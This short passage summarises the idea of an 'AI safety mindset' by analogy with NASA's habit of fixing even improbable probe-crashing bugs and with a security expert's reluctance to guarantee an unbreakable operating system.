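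Space engineers have few chances to learn from failure, because they cannot retrieve a probe after a fatal mistake. *AI safety mindset* describes NASA's practice of fixing any bug that could crash a probe, even one that would occur only if all the planets lined up. Such care makes success more likely, but probes still fail. Yudkowsky imagines asking a security specialist for an operating system that nobody could break into for a century, and the specialist pleads with him not to let the fate of the world depend on it.
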